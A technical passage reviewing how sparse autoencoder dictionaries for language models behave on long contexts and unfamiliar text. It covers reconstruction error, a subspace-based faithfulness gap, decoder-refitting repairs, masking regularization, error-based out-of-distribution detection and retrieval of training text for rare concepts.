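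Pythia, Llama and Gemma models use rotary position embeddings, which act inside attention and add no position vector to the residual stream. This removes one source of error for their dictionaries on long text, and *Llama Scope* found a much milder effect. It tested its dictionaries on 166 documents cut at 8,192 tokens, eight times the training window. Over the last 1,024 positions, squared error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55. *Llama Scope* reports that the degradation levels off at around 8,192 tokens, but the test ends there, so confirming this would require longer documents. Some of the 12% may also come from the change of text, since the test documents came from L-Eval, a benchmark for long-context tasks, and the training text came from SlimPajama.

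### Why a rising error can mislead

Reconstruction error depends on token position even when the text resembles a dictionary's training data. Lieberum and colleagues measured it along 1,024-token sequences for middle-layer Gemma 2 9B dictionaries with 131,000 latents. The error started near zero and rose quickly over the first few tokens. For the residual stream, it kept rising but more and more slowly. For attention outputs, it was nearly flat after 100 tokens, and for MLP outputs, it peaked at about the tenth token and then declined slightly. They suspect that attention matters most when there is a lot of earlier text, while MLP layers mostly process local patterns such as short phrases.

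An average over the training data therefore includes easy early tokens, but the last 1,024 positions of a long document do not, so part of the 12% increase for Llama would probably remain even if the dictionary had been trained on 8,192-token windows.

The long vectors at the start of each window inflate explained variance and also distort comparisons between window lengths. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* evaluated a public Pythia-160M dictionary on 100,000 tokens at three window lengths. As before, PC1 is the direction of greatest variance.

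| Window | First positions in the sample | PC1's share of variance | Total variance unexplained | Variance outside PC1 unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 789 | 87.6% | 2.4% | 19.4% |
| 512 | 205 | 66.6% | 6.3% | 18.9% |
| 2,049, packed | about 49 | 33.0% | 11.9% | 17.8% |

The dictionary is five times worse on the longest windows by the usual score, but slightly better when PC1 is excluded. First tokens inflate the usual score, and a sample of longer windows contains fewer of them. Any comparison across context lengths should exclude PC1 or the tokens with very large norms.

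### Latents that depend on position or earlier text

Some latents represent token position. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines latents that are active on a large share of tokens. It projects the activations from 5,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens onto each latent's decoder direction, then correlates the result with the distance from the last full stop, the last newline and the start of the input. Latents that track position within a sentence or paragraph were prominent before layer 10, while latents that track distance from the start appeared throughout the model. This makes sense because position is always relevant to prediction. For example, predicting a full stop depends on how far into the sentence the model is.

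A latent that tracks a token's distance from the start of the context is likely to cause errors beyond the training window. If the SAE was trained only on positions 1 to 128, training does not constrain the latent's activation at position 5,000.

Other latents depend on earlier text. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives each latent a learned coefficient for how strongly it persists over time. In dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, lengthening the window from 32 to 512 tokens raised the median coefficient only from 0.12 to 0.15, and the 95th percentile from 0.39 to 0.50. The paper concludes that window length hardly matters and uses 256 tokens in its main experiments to save compute. But if the coefficient works as a decay per token, even a latent at 0.50 keeps only about 3% of its earlier activity after five tokens. Persistence that short fits within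 a 32-token window, so the result is weak evidence about concepts that depend on text a thousand tokens back.

Layer depth may matter too. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) reports that last-layer activations become sparser as the input gets longer, while intermediate layers stay relatively stable. This sparsity is in the model's own activations and is separate from a dictionary's L0. The paper attributes the change to harder tasks, and a longer input may be harder for reasons other than its length. If the pattern is general, middle-layer dictionaries are less exposed to this change than last-layer ones. The GPT-2 dictionaries failed worst in early layers, so this can't be the only cause.

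### Separating three causes

Error can rise at late positions because of position information in the activations, concepts that arise only late in a document, or packing artefacts. The frequency argument applies to the second cause. A concept that appears only after position 1,000, such as a reference back to an instruction given pages earlier, has a frequency of zero in 128-token windows, no matter how many windows are used.

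An experiment can separate the three causes by changing what comes before the same tokens. It runs a 100-token passage, from positions 801 to 900 of a long document, through the model once on its own and three more times after different contexts. Each run measures L0 and the squared error outside PC1 on only the last 20 tokens, so that the model always has at least 80 tokens of real text before them. The table shows how the error should change compared with the passage on its own.

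| What comes before the passage | Position information | Late concepts | Packing artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but position numbers start at 801 | higher | same | same |
| 800 tokens from another document | higher | same | higher |
| The document's own 800 tokens | higher | higher | same |

If several causes are present, subtracting the errors gives a rough estimate of how much each contributes. Suppose the error is 20 for the passage alone, and 26, 27 and 32 in the three rows. Position then accounts for 26 − 20 = 6, packing for 27 − 26 = 1 and late concepts for 32 − 26 = 6.

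The method in the first row works for GPT-2 but not for models with rotary embeddings, where attention depends only on the distances between tokens, so shifting every position number changes nothing. Their activations can still depend on how much text came before, so the second row combines the effects of position and packing. Putting only 28 tokens of unrelated text before the passage separates the two effects. The total is then 128 tokens, which is inside the training window, so any rise in error comes from the document boundary.

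The experiment needs a second dictionary that differs only in its training window, for example 1,024 tokens instead of 128. If reconstruction error rises equally in both, late positions are harder to reconstruct whatever the training window. Only the difference in error between the two dictionaries can be attributed to the context-length mismatch, and it should be larger than the difference between random seeds.

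### Long conversations and agent transcripts

People increasingly use models for tasks that fill tens of thousands of tokens with tool outputs, files and the model's own text. In a 50,000-token transcript, a 1,024-token training window covers the first 2% of positions, and a 64-token window covers 0.13%. The 8,192-token test on Llama covers 16%.

A moderate rise in average error may hide the failure of particular latents. For example, a latent for harmful requests that trained mostly on opening messages may respond differently in the tenth turn. Placing the same request after conversations of increasing length and recording the latent's activation tests this directly. L0 is a useful warning sign for dictionaries with fixed thresholds, such as the Llama dictionaries, which were trained with TopK and then switched to thresholds. In a pure TopK dictionary, L0 can't rise above $k$, so the mismatch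 shows up only in the error or in which latents fire. Alarm thresholds set on short text may give more false alarms on long text.

For some purposes, researchers can avoid analysing each token. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) trains dictionaries on the average activation over a whole turn of a conversation. It tests them on single documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, about 150 times as long as the average training example, and reports that they identified a document's high-level concepts more reliably than a per-token dictionary with activations summed over the document. The evidence is a set of example documents. A single average also can't show where in the document a concept appears.

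### What longer windows cost

Longer windows take less extra compute than one might expect. In a standard transformer layer with activations of $n$ entries, the weight matrices need about $12n^2$ multiplications per token at any window length. Attention to earlier tokens adds about $Ln$ per token, so the relative extra cost is

$$\frac{Ln}{12n^2} = \frac{L}{12n} .$$

With $n = 4{,}096$, as in Llama 3.1 8B, a 1,024-token window adds about 2% and a 32,768-token window about 67%.

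The larger cost is variety. Muhamed and colleagues' 2 billion training tokens came from about 15.6 million documents, at 128 tokens each. With 1,024-token windows, the same budget covers about 2 million. Activations from one document are correlated, so the extra tokens add less than their number suggests. If the average correlation between activations in a window is $\rho$, then $m$ of them are worth about

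$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones for estimating an average. With $\rho = 0.05$, 128 activations are worth about 17 and 1,024 are worth about 20. In practice correlation probably falls with distance, which makes the loss smaller. Shuffling spreads a document's activations over many batches, but it doesn't add documents. A buffer of 500,000 vectors holds about 3,900 windows of 128 tokens but only 61 windows of 8,192.

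A better approach is to run long windows through the model and keep a random sample of positions from each. Keeping 128 positions from each 8,192-token window preserves variety and covers late positions, but the model processes 64 tokens for every activation kept. Saving the sampled activations avoids repeating this work. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing them for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them again.

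Training activations can come from a mix of long and short windows. If 10% come from long windows and the rest from ordinary 128-token windows, the model processes about 7.3 tokens per activation kept. A concept found only at late positions is then a tenth as frequent as it would be in a corpus of long windows alone.

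## Reconstruction and explanation quality on unfamiliar text

Besides long documents, people run public dictionaries on other out-of-distribution text, such as financial filings, misspelled messages and adversarial prompts, which differ from the training text in subject, style or format. On such text, reconstruction error can rise and L0, the number of active latents per token, can change. Latents can fire on inputs that their labels don't cover, and removing the latents that matter most to a reconstruction may no longer show what the model relies on. A dictionary can have some of these problems without the others.

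### What changes when the text changes

In the Qwen experiment, error and L0 both rose when each dictionary ran on the other's corpus. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested a controlled shift in *At the Edge of Understanding*. They trained a small GPT-2 with 25 million parameters on TinyStories, a corpus of simple GPT-4-written stories that should contain almost no typos, and trained ReLU dictionaries with 4,096 latents on the same text. As they put one-character typos into a growing share of the words, the number of different latents that fired at least once in a text rose almost linearly. With a typo in every word, this number was nearly 30% higher at layer 6 than on clean text. Because it counts latents across the whole text, it can grow even if L0 stays the same, as long as different typos activate different latents.

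The same group added typos to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. With typos in 5% of the words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. Adding more typos also increased the number of active latents in a public dictionary for the model.

Milder shifts sometimes cause little visible harm. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) evaluated dictionaries for two chat models on Wikipedia articles and on a blend of 64% Pile text, 35% LMSYS conversations and 1% text from experiments on misaligned models. Loss recovered was high on both kinds of text. This is weak evidence of robustness because the Pile contains Wikipedia and loss recovered is measured against a baseline that makes high scores easy to get. One of the models also used Gemma Scope dictionaries, which were not trained on the blend.

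Labels are a separate problem, because researchers write them from examples of familiar text. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this kind of label using image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They gave GPT-5.5 the 25 training images that most activated each latent and asked for a short description. The labels of the active latents fitted new ImageNet images better than corrupted images or images from unfamiliar classes, by an amount that varied by layer.

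*Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift* (ICML 2026) studies CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a shared space, after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. The paper points to a related flaw in scores based on a latent's strongest activations. These scores can overestimate how specific the latent is on unfamiliar images because they ignore the many other images on which it fires weakly. The paper proposes a score that penalises this broad firing.

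A familiar request can activate different latents in an unfamiliar setting. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) changed each of 1,000 prompts in six ways, including adding irrelevant context, wrapping it in a format and editing its punctuation, and compared activations on the same token of the original request. In all 27 public dictionaries they tested, across eight language models, new context and wrappers changed the recurring latents more than small edits to the wording did. On new variants of the same kind of change, these latents moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for randomly chosen latents from the same pool.

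These changes don't prove that the dictionaries were wrong, because the model's activations also depend on context. But Mei and Ma's result is a reason to check labels in the format where people will use them, since a latent labelled from plain documents may respond differently when the same words appear inside a template.

### Testing explanations by removing latents

A dictionary explains a prediction by naming the latents that contributed most to it. To test the explanation, researchers remove those latents from the reconstruction and see how the model's output changes. Lim and colleagues use a measure called normalised comprehensiveness:

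$$\text{nComp} = \frac{\ell_0 - \ell_{\setminus 32}}{|\ell_0 - \ell_\varnothing|} .$$

Here $\ell_0$ is the model's logit for the target token when it runs on the full reconstruction, $\ell_{\setminus 32}$ is the logit without the top 32 latents, and $\ell_\varnothing$ is the logit without any latents. If these are 12, 4 and 2, nComp is 0.8, so removing the top 32 latents lowers the logit by 80% as much as removing all of them. A second measure, nAOPC, averages this ratio over eight counts of removed latents, from 1 to 128.

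Higher nComp is considered better, but values above 1 are hard to interpret because they mean that removing 32 latents lowers the score more than removing all of them. This can happen when the remaining latents reduce the score for the target token. All three scores also come from reconstructions, so nComp measures how concentrated the reconstruction's effect is in a few latents, not whether the reconstruction agrees with the original model. Lim and colleagues therefore also report the absolute change in the model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the real activation.

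One study tested two kinds of dictionary on GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B. One was a TopK SAE on the residual stream, and the other was a transcoder, which predicts an MLP layer's output from its input through sparse latents. The unfamiliar text came from FineWeb pages collected after the models' pretraining, financial filings from the Edgar corpus, and HaluEval, a set of prompts designed to induce hallucinations.

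The unadapted dictionaries' results are less alarming than the study's motivation suggests. An appendix also tests all four dictionaries on held-out text from their own training corpora. The table covers the three for which the appendix gives nComp on that text.

| Unadapted dictionary | nComp, familiar text | FineWeb | Financial filings | Hallucination prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 transcoder | 1.011 | 1.017 | 1.025 | 0.737 |
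| Pythia transcoder | 0.746 | 1.091 | 0.828 | 1.021 |
| Pythia SAE | 1.438 | 1.536 | 1.690 | 1.425 |

Only one of these nine comparisons shows a clear fall. The Pythia SAE's loss change was 0.0246 on familiar text and between 0.0170 and 0.0252 on the other three kinds of text. Scores on different prompts aren't strictly comparable because the target tokens differ, but these results give little evidence that ablation tests generally fail on unfamiliar text. The clearest failure is the GPT-2 transcoder on hallucination prompts.

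### The faithfulness gap

Lim and colleagues propose a geometric explanation for such failures. Most of the squared length of activations lies in relatively few directions, and those directions change with the text. A dictionary trained on one corpus therefore has decoder directions suited to that corpus and may fit another badly.

Let $h$ be the activation that the dictionary tries to rebuild. For each corpus, they compute the second-moment matrix

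$$M = \mathbb{E}\left[h h^{\top}\right] .$$

Its eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the directions with the most average squared length. If $U$ holds the top $r$ of them as columns, then $\Pi = UU^{\top}$ projects any vector onto the space they span, which is the active subspace for that corpus. They call the projection $\Pi_{\text{ID}}$ for the training text (in-distribution) and $\Pi_{\text{OOD}}$ for the new text. $\Pi_{\text{dec}}$ is the matching projection for the dictionary, built from the $r$ main directions of its decoder matrix. The faithfulness gap is

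$$\Delta(\Pi_{\text{dec}}) = \|\Pi_{\text{OOD}} - \Pi_{\text{dec}}\|_F ,$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is zero when the two subspaces are the same and $\sqrt{2r}$ when they are perpendicular.

One bound limits how far the active subspace itself can turn:

$$\|\Pi_{\text{OOD}} - \Pi_{\text{ID}}\|_F \le \frac{2}{\gamma_{\text{ID}}}\, \|M_{\text{OOD}} - M_{\text{ID}}\|_F .$$

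$\gamma_{\text{ID}}$ is the difference between the $r$-th and the next eigenvalue on the training text. If these eigenvalues are nearly equal, a tiny change in the text can change which direction is among the top $r$, and the bound becomes very loose.

Another pair of bounds connects the gap to projection loss, the average squared length lost when activations on the new text are projected onto the decoder's subspace. No subspace of dimension $r$ loses less than $\Pi_{\text{OOD}}$. The excess over that minimum satisfies

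$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{OOD}}}{2}\,\Delta^2 \;\le\; \text{excess loss} \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_d}{2}\,\Delta^2 ,$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_d$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues on the new text and $\gamma_{\text{OOD}}$ is the difference between the $r$-th and the next.

Suppose activations have two entries, $r = 1$, and the average squared length on the new text is 10 along the main direction and 2 along the perpendicular one. If the decoder's main direction is 30 degrees from the new text's, the gap is $\sqrt{2}\sin 30^\circ \approx 0.71$. Projecting onto the decoder's direction loses $10 \times 0.25 + 2 \times 0.75 = 4$, against a minimum of 2. The excess is 2, which matches both bounds. In a larger space the bounds can differ, and one very large eigenvalue can make the upper bound almost useless.

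The theory fits transcoders better than SAEs. The decoder's main directions cover a share $1 - \Delta^2/2r$ of the active subspace, where $\Delta$ is the gap. The table gives this share for the gaps that Lim and colleagues report at $r = 64$. The last column is the share that 64 random directions would cover on average.

| Dictionary | Familiar text | FineWeb | Financial filings | Hallucination prompts | Random directions |
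|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 transcoder | 73% | 70% | 25% | 22% | 8% |
| Pythia transcoder | 53% | 41% | 10% | 15% | 3% |
| GPT-2 SAE | 26% | 26% | 6% | 6% | 8% |
| Pythia SAE | 23% | 19% | 4% | 5% | 3% |

On filings and hallucination prompts, the active subspace overlaps with the training text's by only 8% to 25%, by the same formula. Newer web text causes a milder but not negligible shift, with an overlap of 75% to 82% in GPT-2 and about 54% in Pythia. Even on familiar text, the SAE decoders cover only about a quarter of the active subspace, but this need not make them bad dictionaries. With 24,576 latents in a 768-dimensional space, an SAE's directions can span the whole space. Its 64 main directions depend on where its latents are clustered and ignore how often each latent fires, so an SAE can reconstruct accurately despite a large gap.

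Lim and colleagues also measured what share of the projection loss a better subspace could remove. On filings and hallucination prompts, it was over 99% for every dictionary. But for the Pythia SAE it was also about 99% on familiar text, so a high share doesn't show that a shift has occurred. In their appendix, they bound the change in the model's loss by the projection loss plus a separate term for the distance between the projection and the actual sparse reconstruction, but they don't guarantee that closing the gap raises nComp.

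### Rotating the decoder, then refitting it

The proposed fix, the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer (GAE), changes only the decoder. The model and the encoder stay frozen, so the same latents fire with the same strengths as before.

The first step rotates the decoder's main subspace onto the active subspace of the new text:

$$\widetilde{W}(T) = U_{\text{OOD}}\, T\, U_{\text{dec}}^{\top}\, W_{\text{dec}} .$$

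From right to left, $U_{\text{dec}}^{\top}$ gives each decoder direction's $r$ coordinates in the old subspace, $T$ rotates or reflects those coordinates, and $U_{\text{OOD}}$ maps the result into the new subspace. Any such $T$ closes the gap. GAE uses the one that keeps the decoder closest to the original. Finding it is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. Any part of a decoder direction outside the old subspace is lost.

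The second step fits the decoder to actual activations. For new activations $h_i$ with latent values $z_i$, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|h_i - W z_i - b\|^2 + \lambda_{\text{geom}} \|(I - \Pi_{\text{OOD}})W\|_F^2 + \lambda_{\text{pres}} \|W - \widetilde{W}\|_F^2 .$$

The first term is reconstruction error. The second discourages decoder directions from leaving the new active subspace, and the third keeps them near the rotated directions. Because the $z_i$ are fixed, this is a form of ridge regression that can be solved exactly, without gradient steps.

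For the GPT-2 transcoder on hallucination prompts, Lim and colleagues tried each step alone:

| Version | Gap, $r = 32$ | nComp | Loss change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original decoder | 7.63 | 0.74 | 0.0473 |
| Rotation only | 0 | 0.44 | not stated |
| Refit only | 5.88 | 0.85 | 0.0058 |
| Rotation and refit | 1.59 | 0.96 | 0.0014 |

Closing the gap completely made the explanation worse. Refitting without rotation gave most of the improvement in loss but left most of the gap open. These results suggest that much of the improvement comes from refitting the decoder to the new text, and that the rotation mainly gives the refit a better starting point.

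In four of the six SAE settings, including all three for GPT-2, the chosen configuration was rotation alone, with $r$ at 512 or 1,024. The two steps therefore contribute differently across dictionaries, so it is harder to attribute the results to one mechanism.

### How the repair compared with retraining

GAE estimates the active subspace from 2,000 prompts and, where it refits, also uses about 2,000 unlabelled activations. One adaptation took 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 and 2.9 seconds for Pythia. Fine-tuning the original dictionary on 5 million tokens took about 2 and 12 minutes respectively, and retraining from scratch on 100 million took about 39 minutes and 4 hours. Lim and colleagues also compared GAE with a residual dictionary and with retraining on the model's own samples, following Cho and colleagues. The table gives selected results, including some where GAE did worse. For loss change,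 lower is better.

| Dictionary and text | Measure | Original | Fine-tuned | Retrained | GAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 transcoder, hallucination prompts | nComp | 0.737 | 0.579 | 0.528 | 0.963 |
| GPT-2 SAE, filings | nComp | 0.667 | 0.687 | 0.797 | 0.809 |
| GPT-2 SAE, hallucination prompts | loss change | 0.0406 | 0.0218 | 0.0300 | 0.0017 |
| Pythia SAE, FineWeb | nComp | 1.536 | 1.618 | 1.681 | 1.677 |
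| Pythia SAE, FineWeb | loss change | 0.0216 | 0.0216 | 0.0563 | 0.0207 |
| Pythia SAE, filings | nAOPC | 0.953 | 0.959 | 0.970 | 0.968 |
| Pythia transcoder, FineWeb | loss change | 0.0278 | 0.0264 | 0.0405 | 0.0269 |

GAE had the best score on every measure for GPT-2. On Pythia it won most comparisons and lost the others by tiny margins. The retrained dictionaries look suspiciously weak, though, which makes it less impressive that GAE matched methods using thousands of times more compute. A dictionary trained on the target text should reconstruct it better than one trained on other text, as it did in the Qwen experiment. But retraining the Pythia SAE on FineWeb made its loss change on FineWeb 2.6 times as large. One hundred million tokens may be too few for 65,536 latents, or the settings may not have suited the new text.

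The CLIP study from ICML 2026 found the more usual pattern. It tested a general dictionary on both the base model and the fine-tuned model, and a dictionary trained to match the fine-tuned model on that model alone. As images moved away from ImageNet, the general dictionary got worse on reconstruction error, sparsity, the use of its latents and their selectivity for classes. Accuracy on the downstream task also fell when reconstructions replaced activations. Retraining the dictionary recovered much of the loss. The study has no matched dictionary for the base model, so it's unclear how much of that recovery came from the new images rather than the changed model.

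There are other reasons to treat GAE's lead cautiously:

- Lim and colleagues chose the rank and penalties separately for each setting, using nComp and loss change on held-out text from the same source. Those are also the measures they report. The grid for transcoders has up to 700 combinations, and the quoted times leave the search out. Scoring one setting takes about a minute, so a full search could take longer than retraining.
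- They used a single seed and report no error bars for the main comparison. A difference such as 0.797 against 0.809 could easily disappear with another seed.
- The loss change is sensitive to the sample. For the GPT-2 transcoder on hallucination prompts, it was 0.0014 with 2,048 activations, 0.0121 with 4,096 and 0.0018 with 8,192.
- GAE also raised nComp on familiar text, from 1.011 to 1.109 for the GPT-2 transcoder. Lim and colleagues attribute this to small differences between the sample and the full corpus. It could also mean that the method raises the score for reasons unrelated to distribution shift.

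One larger test used a public Llama Scope dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B with about 131,000 latents. On hallucination prompts, adaptation took about 30 seconds. nComp rose only from 0.789 to 0.794, and the loss change fell from 0.0652 to 0.0602. Fine-tuning on about 200,000 activations took more than five hours and did slightly worse than adaptation on both measures.

### What a frozen encoder can't repair

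GAE's reconstruction depends on the text only through the latent activations $z$. If no latent responds to a concept, $z$ is the same whether or not the concept is present, and so is the repaired dictionary's reconstruction.

Refitting a dictionary can reduce its error even if it still has no latent for a concept. Suppose a concept in financial filings adds a vector of length 10 on half of the tokens, and no latent responds to it. The original dictionary has a squared error of 100 on those tokens and 0 on the others, or 50 on average. The refit can add half of the vector to the decoder bias, which leaves a squared error of 25 on every token. The average error halves, but the dictionary still can't distinguish tokens with the concept from tokens without it. Someone who judged the refit by reconstruction alone would think it had partly learned the concept.

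If a latent for a related concept responds, the refit can turn its decoder direction towards the missing concept. This improves reconstruction on the new text but changes what the latent represents. Lim and colleagues checked for this change in latents related to nationalities, first names and professions. After the refit, the latents still pushed the relevant tokens in the same direction as before in 93% to 96% of cases, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.93. That is reassuring for common concepts that already had latents. The concepts of interest in a specialised subject often have none, and representing them requires training new encoder rows.

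### Masking tokens to discourage shortcuts

An alternative is to make the dictionary more robust before using it on unfamiliar text. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, suspect that dictionaries learn shortcuts from words that often occur together. For example, a latent for words beginning with S may activate on only some of them because more specific latents activate on the rest. This effect, called absorption, reduces the number of active latents on the training text, but a latent that misses arbitrary cases is a poor detector when the text changes.

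The method randomly replaces tokens with an ellipsis before the text enters the language model. The model stays frozen and the SAE's loss keeps its usual form, but the activations come from the altered text. With a replacement probability of 0.3, two given tokens both remain 49% of the time, and a run of five remains intact only 17% of the time. The dictionary therefore trains on many concepts without the others that usually appear with them.

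Matryoshka dictionaries of 4,096 latents were trained on 500 million tokens from the web portion of the Pile, with and without masking. Higher is better for every measure in this table, including the absorption score, which rises as absorption falls. Probing accuracy is measured with classifiers that use only a few latents.

| Model and L0 | Absorption score, plain → masked | Probing accuracy, plain → masked | Explained variance, plain → masked |
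|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 20 | 86.1 → 88.5 | 73.5 → 75.6 | 72.2 → 71.3 |
| Pythia-160M, 80 | 94.7 → 96.4 | 78.7 → 77.7 | 82.3 → 82.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 20 | 90.8 → 94.6 | 74.5 → 74.2 | 53.5 → 53.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 80 | 99.0 → 97.3 | 74.7 → 74.2 | 64.5 → 64.8 |

Masking helped most when few latents were active. At an L0 of 80 it made absorption worse in Gemma, and its effect on probing was mixed throughout.

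In a robustness test on eight shifted datasets, masking raised the average score of classifiers trained on the latents by 1.48% for Pythia and 2.4% for Gemma at an L0 of 20. Classifiers trained on the raw activations still did better than those on either dictionary. Masking didn't improve ordinary probing in Gemma, so the gain there seems specific to shifted data. In Pythia, it improved probing on both ordinary and shifted data, so the gain may just reflect a better dictionary.

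None of this establishes that shortcuts were the cause. Masking also exposes the dictionary to more varied activations, which might help with unfamiliar text even if no shortcut existed. Testing on the shifted datasets at several sparsity levels would help separate these explanations, since masking reduced absorption at some levels and increased it at others. If shortcuts were the cause, robustness should improve only where absorption falls. The gains also need to be compared with the variation between random seeds, which could produce differences of one or two points on its own.

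### Error as a warning sign

A dictionary that struggles with unfamiliar text can at least reveal that the text is unfamiliar. Suresh and colleagues combine reconstruction error and latent use in what they call an energy score:

$$F(x) = \frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{s} + \sum_i f_i(x) \log \frac{1 - p_i}{p_i} .$$

$s$ is the median error on the training text and $p_i$ is the fraction of training examples on which latent $i$ fires. Rare latents add more to the score than common ones. A latent with activation 2 adds about 13.8 if it fires on one in a thousand training examples and nothing if it fires on half of them.

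With typos in half of the words, the toy model's average score was 568.7, compared with 527.9 for the same text without typos. With typos in 20% of the words, the scores overlapped heavily with those of the training text, so a threshold on the score would miss many such texts or raise many false alarms. The reconstruction error term is typically about 1 on training text, so if the score is computed per token, an average above 500 comes almost entirely from the latents.

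The method needs dictionaries whose L0 can rise, so Suresh and colleagues used only those trained with an $L_1$ penalty. With TopK, unfamiliar text can still activate unusual latents. The detector by Karmacharya and colleagues uses unusual latent activations rather than reconstruction error. It compares an image's latent activations with the average pattern for the class that the classifier predicted, then averages the similarity over several layers. For a vision transformer, its AUROC was 98.6% on handwritten digits, where 50% is guessing, but 72.6% on SSB-Hard, whose classes are much closer to ImageNet's. A threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images also accepted 84% of the SSB-Hard ones. General language models have no fixed list of classes to compare with, so this method doesn't transfer to them directly.

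Total error can also mislead in both directions when one direction dominates the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* splits the unexplained share of variance exactly:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\, \text{FVU}_{\parallel} + (1 - w_1)\, \text{FVU}_{\perp} .$$

As before, $w_1$ is the dominant direction's share of the variance. The other two terms are the unexplained shares of the variance along that direction and outside it. Suppose $w_1$ is 90%, and on familiar text the dictionary reconstructs that direction perfectly and leaves 20% of the rest unexplained, for a total error of 2%. If unfamiliar content doubles the error on the rest to 40%, the total rises only to 4%. If instead the dominant direction drifts and 5% of it goes unexplained, the total rises to 6.5%, even though the dictionary handles the content as well as before. A useful alarm should therefore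 measure error outside the dominant direction and compare it with the error on familiar text of similar length and at similar positions.

A low reconstruction error doesn't show that the latents are right, since broad latents can reconstruct a concept that has no latent of its own. A high error is also ambiguous, because the text may be unfamiliar to the language model or only to the dictionary. In the TinyStories experiment, text unfamiliar to one is unfamiliar to both, since the model and the dictionary were trained on the same text. With most public dictionaries, text can be unfamiliar to the dictionary but not to the model. The Llama dictionary that Suresh and colleagues used was trained on chat conversations, but Llama was pretrained on far more varied text, so Python code might give a high error although Llama handles code well. Checking the model's next-token loss on the text helps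 to separate the two cases. If the model predicts the text about as well as it predicts familiar text, the high error probably comes from the dictionary's training data.

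## Selecting and reweighting text to reach rare concepts

If none of a dictionary's latents responds to a concept, refitting the decoder can't add one that does. Adding one requires further training on text where the concept is common, but a researcher interested in physics or toxic language may have only a few pages of such text. Muhamed and colleagues used a small sample like this to search a large general corpus for related text, then fine-tuned an existing dictionary on what they found. They also tested a loss that gives more weight to the tokens the dictionary reconstructs worst.

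### From a small sample to millions of tokens

The method has three steps:

1. Collect a seed set, a small amount of text on the subject.
2. Score the documents in a large corpus, ideally the language model's own pretraining text, by how closely they relate to the seed set, and keep the best.
3. Continue training a general dictionary on the retrieved text with its usual loss.

For physics, retrieval expanded a seed set of 9,200 tokens from arXiv papers to 13.9 million tokens from OpenWebText. The general dictionary was a public one with 16,384 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2B. It was also trained on text from OpenWebText, so retrieval mainly changed the proportions of a corpus already sampled to train the dictionary.

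OpenWebText contains about 40 gigabytes of text, or roughly 9 billion tokens, so 13.9 million tokens is about 0.15% of it. If a concept occurs 90 times in the whole corpus and the search finds half of those occurrences, its frequency rises more than 300-fold, from 1 in 100 million to about 3 in a million. That may still be too rare. By the rough relation that Templeton and colleagues measured, a dictionary with 16,384 live latents has an even chance of covering a concept that occurs about 61 times per million tokens. Even a search that found all 90 occurrences would reach only 6.5 per million. To reach 61 per million, the search would have to find about 850 occurrences, or the researcher would have to retrieve less text and accept less variety.

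Muhamed and colleagues compared three ways to score documents. BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, adds up a score for each word that the document shares with the seed set:

$$\text{score} = \sum_w \text{idf}(w)\, \frac{(k_1 + 1)\, c_w}{c_w + k_1 (1 - b + b\,\ell/\bar{\ell})} .$$

Here $c_w$ is the number of times word $w$ appears in the document, $\ell$ is the document's length and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length. The weight $\text{idf}(w)$ is higher for rarer words. In a common version of the formula, it is 9.2 for a word found in one document in 10,000 and 0.7 for a word found in half of all documents. Each additional mention of a word adds less to the score, so with the usual $k_1 = 1.2$ and a document of average length, ten mentions count about twice as much as one.

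BM25 misses documents that are on the right subject but use different words from the seed set. Dense retrieval avoids this. It uses a neural network to turn each text into a vector, then ranks documents by their cosine similarity to the seed set. The network here was Contriever, a publicly available retrieval model.

TracIn scores a candidate $z$ by how much training on it should help with the seed text $z'$. If a training step on $z$ moves the dictionary's weights by $-\eta \nabla L(z)$, the loss on $z'$ changes by approximately

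$$-\eta\, \nabla L(z) \cdot \nabla L(z') ,$$

so the dot product of the two gradients is the score. For the decoder weights, this has a simple form. Let $r = x - \hat{x}$ be the reconstruction error on a token and $f$ its latent activations. The decoder's gradient is $-2 r f^\top$, so for two tokens the dot product is

$$4\,(r \cdot r')\,(f \cdot f') .$$

The TracIn score is high when the two tokens activate the same latents and the errors on them point in the same direction. TracIn therefore favours text on which the dictionary fails in the same way as on the seed set. BM25 and dense retrieval compare only the texts, regardless of what the dictionary already represents. But TracIn needs a gradient for every candidate, so Muhamed and colleagues first used BM25 or dense retrieval to cut the corpus to 1% of its size, then reranked what remained with TracIn.

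### How the retrieval methods compared

Each fine-tuning run on physics lasted 1,000 updates. As a control, Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned the same dictionary on the full OpenWebText corpus to see the effect of extra training without data selection. They measured the language model's perplexity when reconstructions replaced its activations, at L0 values from 60 to 140, and averaged the curves over three seeds. The two test sets were 4.8 million tokens from arXiv physics papers, in the same style as the seed set, and 700,000 tokens of physics questions and instructions.

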